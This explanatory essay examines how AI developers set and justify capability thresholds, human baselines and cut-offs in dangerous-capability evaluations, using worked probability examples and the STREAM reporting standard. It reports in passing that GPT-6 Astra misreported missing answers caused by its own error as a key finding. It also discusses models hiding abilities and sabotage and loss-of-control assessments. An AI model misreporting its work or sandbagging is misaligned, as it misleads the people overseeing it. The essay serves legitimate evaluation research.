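At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. If no automated test result crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the capability threshold. If any result does, the group can conclude that the model has reached the capability threshold or ask for more evidence, such as an outside laboratory study. The policy does not specify how many indicative thresholds a model must cross. If a model appears likely to reach a capability threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before making a formal decision.

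In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI announced steps to strengthen its safeguards. It later took the precaution of treating GPT-6 Astra as High after the model crossed three of the company's four indicative thresholds.

OpenAI also took precautions when it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, slowing the model's development, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Twenty-five days later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

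These rules may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Under Google's current policy, from April 2026, Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold. An alert threshold is meant to flag a model if it, or an improved version of it, might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google can lower the alert threshold or test more often if progress speeds up.

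When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and then makes a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If Google finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original margin was too wide. But it moves a cut-off after a model has crossed it, so Google should justify the change with evidence other than the score that set off the alert.

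The companies also measure uplift from different baselines. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. In its Opus 4 tests, Anthropic used the tools available in 2023 as the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed year keeps the baseline from rising with each new model, but may become too inflexible as other risks and resources change.

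### Do these tests work in only one direction?

Critics object that failing an easy test can show that a model lacks a capability, but passing one can't show that the model has it. When a model passes, developers build a harder test, and the argument over what a pass shows starts again. Developers could eventually have a dangerous model and no test result convincing enough to justify costly measures such as withholding it.

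A worked example shows how far this is true. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a safe one 40% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.9%

If it passes, the chance rises to

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 21%

Failing the test makes danger about eleven times less likely, while passing only doubles its probability. The critics are right that a pass is weaker evidence than a fail, but it is still informative. Passing four independent tests of this kind would raise the probability to 78%. In practice it would rise more slowly, because written tests share a weakness, which is that they don't show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work.

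Whether a 21% probability is enough to justify a response depends on the burden the response imposes. If the harm prevented would be 100 times as great as the burden of stronger safeguards, the safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above 1%. If withholding the model is 50 times as burdensome as the safeguards, withholding it is worthwhile only above 50%. A single pass would therefore justify the safeguards but not withholding the model.

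A poor score is reassuring only if the elicitation was good. Suppose weak elicitation lowers the pass rate to 60% for dangerous models and 25% for safe ones. A pass still raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 21%, but a failure lowers it only to 5.6%, instead of the 0.9% it would reach with good elicitation.

One proposed remedy is to add intermediate warning levels below the final thresholds. Developers can't ethically test whether someone could use a model to make and release a real weapon, and they can always cite one unproven step as a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Intermediate levels would instead depend on measurable results, such as how quickly people finish a task in an uplift trial or how often an expert has to correct the model. Developers would commit in advance to the results that trigger each level. When a model reached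 a level, its developer would have to strengthen the safeguards or justify not doing so.

Google's policy now includes lower levels, called Tracked Capability Levels. The one for biological and similar weapons covers a material risk of attacks that cause "significant but not severe harm". Because it is defined by a smaller harm rather than a measurable step towards a larger one, evaluators still have to infer the risk of a real attack from a test score. The proposed levels would partly avoid this problem, but each would need its own cut-off, which adds another chance of a false alarm.

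SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends the tests as a practical compromise, ranking them above theoretical arguments and below real-world uplift studies. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model, while an uplift study large enough to be informative costs millions. Researchers might repeat such a study once a year, and developers will release several new models in that time.

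SecureBio also stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly flagging a safe one. It builds such tests, so it has an interest in the argument, but it acknowledges that they have serious weaknesses. For example, answers can leak into training data, and a developer could suppress a model's score while its underlying ability kept growing.

SecureBio proposes using uplift studies to identify which test scores predict real success. For example, researchers could test newer models on the DNA sequences that earlier models often got wrong in the laboratory trial. If scores on such tests correlated with uplift across several trials, evaluators could base a cut-off on measured uplift instead of a panel's opinion or an earlier model's score. SecureBio considers only one trial so far large enough to count, and one trial can't establish that correlation.

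## What replaces the human mark once models pass it

GPT-6 Astra outscored all 36 virologists on VCT, so no cut-off taken from their scores can rule anything out for Astra or a stronger model. Models have passed the human mark on many other tests too. Developers still have to decide whether each new model has reached a capability threshold, increasingly without a human score to compare it with.

### What a passed test still shows

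When a model scores above a rule-out cut-off, evaluators lose their argument that it isn't dangerous, even though nobody has shown that it is.

As models improve, even a pass becomes weaker evidence of danger. In an earlier calculation, a dangerous model passed a test 95% of the time and a safe one 40% of the time, so a pass raised the probability of danger from 10% to 21%. If safe models improve until they also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability at 10%. About the only informative result would then be an unexpectedly low score, which would suggest poor elicitation or a model that is hiding its ability.

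Evaluators can build a harder test, which restores the argument until models pass that one too. They can instead ask people for a judgement, or act as though the model has reached the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's later system cards on AI research show the company trying all three.

### Anthropic's AI research tests

In 2025 Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". To rule out that a model had reached this threshold, the company set cut-offs on short, well-defined tasks: difficult software repairs, forecasting a time series, training a language model and writing a compiler.

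Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached the cut-offs. Anthropic noted in the system card that the model had barely done so, and concluded that it was still below the threshold. Part of the evidence was now a survey of 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. None of them believed the model could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering role. Anthropic expected it to struggle to investigate problems and work with colleagues as a junior researcher would, and to lose its way over several weeks of self-directed work. But Anthropic thought models with highly effective scaffolding might not be very far from the threshold.

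Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same cut-offs three months later. Anthropic had used the survey to supplement the tests for Opus 4.5, but for Opus 4.6 it relied primarily on the survey and on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work. The 16 researchers it surveyed this time also said that the model could not do the job.

Anthropic had dropped these tests by the time of Mythos 5.1. In September 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5.1 in AI research but was "far from substituting" for Anthropic's scientists and engineers.

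None of the 18 staff surveyed held the opposite view. But even if about 15% of similar staff held it, a random sample of 18 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. With a sample of 16, the same is true if about 17% held it.

Bias is a bigger worry than sampling error. The respondents work for the company that wants to release the model, and they probably discuss its abilities with one another, so their answers aren't independent. Heavy users are worth asking because they know the model's failures best. But they have learned to work around those failures by planning and checking the work themselves, and they may not know how well the model would do with software that took over those tasks. A survey can therefore underestimate the model's abilities because of weak elicitation, just as a test can.

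Still, a survey like this is real evidence, because if Opus 4.5 had been able to do a junior colleague's whole job, at least one of 18 people who used it all day would probably have noticed.

### A junior researcher whom nobody measured

A survey can ask whether a model could replace a junior researcher without anyone measuring how junior researchers perform. Each respondent then supplies a human baseline from memory. One may compare the model with a gifted recruit at the end of their first year, and another with an average recruit in their first month.

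Respondents may also disagree about what help the recruit has. A new researcher at Anthropic can use Claude, so some may compare the model with a person who has the model's help. The mark then rises with every release, and a model might never pass it. Others may picture a recruit without AI, but the company no longer employs researchers who work that way.

The word "fully" delays a yes even further. Suppose the job consists of 20 kinds of work, and the model has a 95% chance of being good enough at each. If these chances are independent, the chance that it is good enough at all 20 is

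0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36%

A respondent could correctly answer no about a model that does 19 of the 20 well. Such a model might already have sped up research a great deal, which is much of what makes the capability dangerous. The question fits Anthropic's wording of the threshold, but it is a poor way to get early warning.

Anthropic could measure this baseline by giving ten new hires and the model the same month of assignments and asking managers to grade the results without knowing who produced them. That would cost ten months of a junior salary and take some of the managers' time. Hiding the model's identity would be difficult for work that involves meetings and messages, but the company would at least learn how often its recruits succeed.

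An easier improvement is to ask about smaller pieces of the job. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ divides a frontier company's research into more than 60 tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. These ratings are also judgements, but a reader can dispute them one at a time, and the average starts to rise long before AI can do the last task.

### From cut-offs to an overall assessment

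In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic said that it no longer expected its tests for AI R&D-4 to be "load-bearing". Under the policy then in force, a model that crossed the threshold needed stronger security, which Opus 4.5 already had, and an argument that the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals was acceptable. Anthropic committed to making that argument in a "sabotage risk report" for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, so it would comply with its policy whether or not a model had crossed the threshold. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026.

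That month Anthropic also changed the policy. Under the old one, the main question was whether a model had crossed a threshold and so needed the next level of safeguards. The new one calls for an overall assessment of risk, which can weigh a model's abilities together with its likely behaviour and the safeguards around it. Capability thresholds remain, including those for chemical and biological weapons, but they are now part of a broader argument about risk.

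There is a good case for this. Near a cut-off, which ten experts are chosen or how many attempts are allowed can decide a yes-or-no question, and a company that wants to release its model has a motive to answer no. A capable model behind strong safeguards may also be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can misuse. And Anthropic writes a risk report for every stronger model, which is the work that crossing the threshold would have required, so it matters less if a model is wrongly judged to be below the threshold.

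The argument against using an overall assessment is that it binds the developer less than a fixed cut-off does. Outsiders can see that a model's score of 33% is above a cut-off of 20%, but they can't see whether a risk has stopped being "low". A developer that loses one piece of evidence can also put more weight on another, so no particular result has to change the conclusion.

That objection is right about cut-offs in general, but Anthropic's had already become largely ineffective. Two successive models reached them without triggering the AI R&D-4 requirements. An overall assessment could restore some of what the cut-offs once offered if the developer stated in advance which findings would change its conclusion.

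In October, METR reviewed one of these assessments, the August 2026 risk report in which Anthropic maintained that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

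Anthropic began writing sabotage reports partly to avoid difficult judgments about capability, yet METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of a judgment about capability. This is a serious problem for the new approach, because models have passed the tests that once supported such judgments.

An invented calculation shows how quickly the conclusion could change. Suppose serious harm requires a model that is capable of it (1% likely), that would attempt it (30%) and that could get past the safeguards (50%). The risk is

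0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15%

If the chance that the model is capable rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 7.5%. A developer that relies on the 1% figure has to know when it stops being true.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analyses that don't depend on a human score. These include assessing whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth inside the company.

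### Novel weapons and a handful of experts

For biological weapons, Anthropic had trouble even defining what to measure. Its 2025 policy included a threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. In an expert uplift trial, people who used Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than people who used earlier models, though the remaining errors would still have made their protocols fail. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but said this was less clear than it would like. It had a limited understanding of what such state programmes can do, partly because it couldn't obtain restricted information. Recruiting more human baseliners could not have solved this problem, because the people whose performance matters for the comparison work in secret.

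A model crosses the current threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the very scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor the later Mythos 5.1 crossed it.

For Mythos 5.1, the assessment came mostly from exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get this kind of help from the model. The model showed poor strategic judgement, did not produce expert-level ideas, and gave technical guidance more confidently than its accuracy justified. These observations are closer to the real obstacle than a quiz score, and other experts can examine the reasons behind them. But a weakness in the model protects the public only against attackers who share it, so the model's poor strategic judgement would not hold back a team with sound judgement of its own.

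Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but they criticized how heavily the assessment depended on a few people. The exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

Suppose a quarter of qualified chemists would find the model good enough to replace a scarce colleague. The chance that none of three chemists would think so is 0.75<sup>3</sup>, or 42%. With nine chemists, it is under 8%. A larger group would also be more likely to include someone skilled at getting good work out of a model.

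The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess for autonomy risks but had disclosed no such check for chemical and biological risks. They added that the newest automated CB-2 test they knew of, the RNA design task, dated from May 2026. They warned that exercises of this kind take experts a long time, and that faster progress will leave less time before each release.

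Anthropic has since used its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 to judge other models. It placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses the company considered disqualifying. That is reasonable if the earlier judgement was right, but if a few experts misjudged Mythos 5.1, Anthropic has cleared two models based on the same mistake.

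### Tests that need a judge

AI companies can train models on any work that a computer can grade, so evaluators who want a test that models haven't passed have turned to work that people must judge.

The November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks of this kind, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

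The gap may be closing. METR rates the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and rated models of a year ago "clearly below the bar". Apparently, a design can narrowly clear that bar and still be of no use to METR. Anyone setting a cut-off on this task would first have to decide whether a design must only clear the bar or also be useful to METR. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

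Epoch AI judged AI models by whether it would accept their work from its own staff. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* introduced the approach of giving an AI tasks that people do regularly and judging the results subjectively. In that first attempt, AI failed all of the tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger round in October, when six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

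In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch scored AI models' work by the share of rubric items it satisfied, using the criteria that its employees have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

Some of the failures were errors of judgement that an automatic marker might well have missed. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

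*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones that lead Epoch's index of general capability. None met the employee standard.

A pass mark of 100% can hide how close a model is to passing. Suppose a task has 20 rubric items and the model satisfies each one independently of the others.

| Chance of satisfying each item | Chance that Epoch accepts the work |
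|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model's item score could rise from 65% to 90% while almost all of its work remained unacceptable, and a few more points would then make most of it acceptable. Real items aren't independent, and Hong, Burnham and Bye suspect that models pick up the easier ones first, so 65% of the items may represent much less than 65% of the difficulty. Even so, a safety team should watch the item scores as well as the share of work accepted, because that share alone would give little warning.

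Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. If Epoch had kept it as a twelfth task and given it full marks, the average would have been about 68%. The difference is small so far, but if Epoch keeps dropping each task that AI becomes able to do, the test will always consist of tasks AI can't do, and "none met our standard" will stay true however much work AI has taken over.

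The employee standard describes what an employer expects, which may be more than employees deliver in a first draft. The Remote Labor Index instead uses real freelance projects that paid professionals completed. Human evaluators compare the AI's result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out. Fable 5 has since scored 15.8%, about double Opus 4.8's 8.3%, although better scaffolding accounts for some of the rise since the test's release.

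Such results are good evidence that current models can't take over whole jobs, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are. A flaw like a chart too cluttered for Epoch's website wouldn't hinder an attacker, and a research company can gain a great deal from drafts that its staff have to correct.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's newest AI research threshold is based on the pace of progress and no longer mentions a junior researcher. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

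This is a better measure of the danger, because a company could double its pace while still employing all its junior researchers. It also relies on a new kind of human baseline, the speed at which people made progress largely without AI, which nobody can measure again because those years can't be rerun.

In September, Anthropic said in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and that external testing by METR was consistent with this. Before the model's release, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

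Six weeks later, with far more access to internal data, METR reached a more worrying conclusion. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

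Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval around METR's estimate as roughly 1.3-fold to 3-fold. The threshold of 2 is well inside it, so the data can't settle which side Anthropic is on. Two further choices could move the answer:

- **How much of the speed-up AI must explain.** If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.6 times as fast. That falls short if AI must produce the whole doubling, but may be enough if the doubling need only be plausibly attributable to AI.
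- **Which years supply the baseline.** METR's reference period runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping with some research. If that help had made progress 1.2 times as fast on average, today's pace is about 2.4 times what it would have been without AI.

The measured pace of progress also depends on which models are included. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders normally can't do, raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

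Readers also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It reported that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

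Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That week, the company had told prospective investors in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to its observations of current models.

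Letting a developer treat a threshold as met based on expectation works like a safety buffer, because the developer can act before the measurements are conclusive. With an interval of 1.3 to 3, a developer that waited for proof of a doubling might not act until the true speed-up was well above two. The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation by comparing a score with a cut-off. The company's motives are also mixed, because a firm that is selling shares may want to advertise rapid progress but must also warn investors about risks.

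## How to report and stress-test a baseline and a cut-off

To judge a claim that a model scored "below the expert baseline", readers need to know whether the developer tested 36 specialists or three, and whether it chose its cut-off before or after seeing the model's score. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, sets out what developers should disclose. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

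### What STREAM covers

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat (3), test construction and grading (9), elicitation (3), the model's results (3), baselines (5) and interpretation (5). Normally no more than 23 apply to one evaluation, because some criteria are only for human-graded tests and others only for automatically graded ones, and the criteria also differ for tests with and without a human baseline.

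Each criterion has minimum requirements and further requirements for full credit. A report earns nothing if it misses any part of the minimum, half a point if it meets the minimum, and a full point if it also meets all or most of the further requirements. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

The standard covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Reports on uplift trials and expert red-teaming need other details. Developers get credit only for what the model report contains, so a human baseline that appears only in the test's original paper does not count.

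STREAM grades the reporting and leaves readers to judge the quality of the test. The developer in the invented case could score well by disclosing that it had rushed its virologists. Its baseline would still be too low, but readers would know why.

### What a report must say about baselines and cut-offs

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Whether the test can show that a model has or lacks the capability | The scores that would show it, the reasons, and when the evaluators chose them |
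| People | Number, field, and education or experience | How the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Human scores | A suitable statistic, such as the mean | Its uncertainty, and any differences from the model's test |
| Human conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives, and time actually spent |
| Other conditions for the model | Results of any major variations, or a statement that there were none | Whether the report includes the highest score under any condition, and whether the evaluators checked for leaked questions |
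| Conclusion | What evidence would have led to a higher risk rating | Whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider |

A report can earn half a point for its cut-off without giving a number. This is generous, because without a number readers can't tell how close the model came to the cut-off.

The requirement about the conclusion addresses a gap described earlier, which is that developers rarely specify in their policies how many cut-offs a model must cross. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells the British and American AI institutes beforehand that it will raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.

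A developer without a human baseline must explain why. McCaslin and colleagues expect most valid reasons to be either that a baseline is infeasible (because of cost, law or safety) or that it would be uninformative. A baseline is uninformative when a task is trivially easy for people or when earlier models already score far above experts. For full credit, the developer must support its reason, for instance with a rough cost estimate.

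The report must also offer another way to interpret the score. In one example, eight biosecurity experts agree after three rounds of a modified Delphi exercise that scores of 45 to 65% are moderately concerning and higher scores are highly concerning. Developers of less advanced models may instead show that a leading model scores higher than theirs. That comparison is reassuring only if the leading model would be safe if released in the same way. If it is safe only because its developer monitors its use and blocks some requests, a somewhat weaker model that anyone can download could still be dangerous.

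### How published reports have fared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The three graders had helped to write the standard, but they invited the companies to dispute the grades.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 on a set of long-form biology questions. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Even a report combining the best practice from all three would have met only 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, 8 of them in full. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion.

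These were among the most detailed reports of the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists no biological or chemical evaluations for DeepSeek's R1.

Two of the omissions affected how readers would understand the results. When the graders added the expert scores missing from Google's report, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the virologists answered the standard version of VCT, which is harder than the one Google used.

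OpenAI also used an easier version of VCT, with a single correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on it. On the harder version, SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. The questions also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole change. An evaluator who used o1's score as the cut-off would have seen no advance on the easier version and a nine-point advance on the harder one.

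Later checks are broader but less specific to dangerous capabilities. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside groups supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did. The audit relied on structured databases, so some of the missing details may appear in the original reports.

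Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result reported by only one party, so readers seldom have a second measurement to compare it with.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on risk assessment, and none scored above a C+. That grade also covers uplift trials and outside testing. The Index urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

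It is unclear whether reporting is improving. In 2025, the STREAM graders had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns that leading AI companies are disclosing less. Both could be right, because the AI Index covers far more than biological and chemical tests.

### A sensitivity check

A report can satisfy all of STREAM's criteria and still leave readers unsure whether another reasonable choice would have reversed its conclusion. General research checklists also omit many known concerns about evaluations. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compared 22 such concerns with the checklists of two major research venues and found that ACL's addressed eight and NeurIPS's six.

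A sensitivity check shows how much the conclusion depends on the evaluators' choices:

1. Before testing, list the defensible options for the comparison group, statistic, testing conditions, cut-off and combination rule, with a reason for each.
2. Work out the verdict for every combination of options.
3. Report how many combinations give a different verdict from the main one.
4. For each choice, count how often changing it alone reverses the verdict.

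Most of this is arithmetic on scores evaluators already have. Only changes to the testing conditions require more model runs or more sessions with people.

In the invented case, the developer ruled the capability out because its model scored 30% and ten virologists averaged 40%. It could have compared the model with science graduates, who averaged 6%. It could have used 80th percentiles instead of averages, which would have given 48% for the virologists and, say, 10% for the graduates. With better elicitation, the model scored 44%. The developer could also have set the cut-off a fifth below the human score as a safety margin. These four choices, with two options each, give 16 combinations.

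| Human score | Cut-off | Model at 30% | Model at 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' mean | 40% | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Virologists' mean, with margin | 32% | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Virologists' 80th percentile | 48% | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Virologists' 80th percentile, with margin | 38.4% | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Graduates' mean or 80th percentile, with or without margin | 4.8–10% | Not ruled out (all four) | Not ruled out (all four) |

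The original verdict holds in 5 of the 16 combinations. Of the four choices, the comparison group matters most. Switching from virologists to graduates reverses the verdict in five of the eight combinations of the other three choices. Changing how the evaluators test the model reverses it in three of eight, changing the statistic in one of eight, and changing the margin in one of eight.

Evaluators shouldn't simply adopt the conclusion that most combinations support, because some options become indefensible once the results are in. After the model has scored 44%, nobody can reasonably use its 30% score to rule out the capability. Of the eight remaining combinations, only one still rules it out, and that one requires a cut-off at the virologists' 80th percentile with no safety margin. The developer would have to defend that cut-off or withdraw its conclusion.

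The right baseline group depends on how much help the novice in the threat model needs. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that red-teaming results depend heavily on the people and resources involved. It calls for evaluators to specify more precisely whom they mean to represent.

The rule for combining tests can matter even more. Suppose the model also took a second test and scored far below that test's cut-off. If crossing either cut-off is enough to prevent a rule-out, the table still applies. If the model must cross both to prevent one, all 16 combinations lead to a rule-out.

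The table treats the scores as exact, although with ten experts and 50 questions the gap between the model and the experts' mean has a standard error of seven or eight points. A developer could also pad the list with lenient options, such as the best virologist's 58%, which would rule out the capability at either model score, with or without the margin. An outsider should therefore see the list before testing starts.

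The same check can show that a finding is robust. GPT-6 Astra leads on VCT under every choice of statistic and either treatment of its refusals, whereas its result on the tacit-knowledge test depends on both choices.

### Objections to stricter baselines

One objection is cost. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, 15 experts each work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. That is small compared with the cost of developing a benchmark, and several developers can use the same baseline. But tasks that take weeks cost far more, and some specialists are too scarce to recruit in useful numbers.

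Cost can therefore justify a small human baseline or none at all, but not hiding the size of a baseline. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria, and a few sentences were enough for many of them. The sensitivity check also takes little work, and it can show whether more experts are worth paying for. If every defensible option leads to the same verdict by a wide margin, a larger panel would add little.

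Another objection is that publishing details could help attackers or let test questions leak into training data. This is a good reason to withhold some questions and answers, but publishing the number of experts, their time limit and the spread of their scores would not help anyone make a weapon. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends disclosing procedures, evaluators' credentials and checks of a test's validity, but not necessarily the questions in use.

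STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details without penalty if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement about them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive information that is not central to the results, and restricting who can read high-risk reports. Readers then have to trust the people who saw the full version. Redaction can also remove the most informative evidence, as it did in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace.

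The strongest objection is that a developer who adds safeguards as a precaution doesn't need a precise baseline. This objection fits Ho and Berg's view of the Opus 4 decision.

This is right when every plausible result would lead to the same decision. In the earlier example, stronger safeguards were worthwhile above a 1% chance that the model was dangerous, and withholding it was worthwhile only above 50%. If the defensible baselines put that chance anywhere between 5 and 60%, the developer should add the safeguards whichever baseline is right, but a better baseline could still change the decision about withholding the model, because 50% lies within the range.

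Precision therefore matters more as precautions become more disruptive. A filter that occasionally refuses a harmless question needs little evidence to justify it. Barring most biologists from a useful model or halting a company's research for months needs more.

The objection fails when the developer concludes that a model needs no further safeguards. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI's report on o3 for this reason. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but judged that o3 had not reached the High threshold. o3 matched or substantially beat the experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was nearing saturation. OpenAI did not explain how it reached its conclusion or what result would have changed its mind.

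A developer that adopts one level of safeguards as a precaution usually also claims that the next level is unnecessary. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4, it also ruled out the need for ASL-4. It could take the precaution without precise evidence that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold, but ruling out ASL-4 required good evidence that the model was below the higher threshold.

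Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing to support such a claim in an uplift trial. The researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be acceptable, then test whether the data exclude anything larger. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, the 95% interval for the uplift ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the researchers had set a limit of 2.8-fold beforehand, the figure Anthropic used in its planning trial, the result would have supported a claim that any uplift on those tasks was acceptably small. It would not have done so with a twofold limit, because the interval extends above 2.
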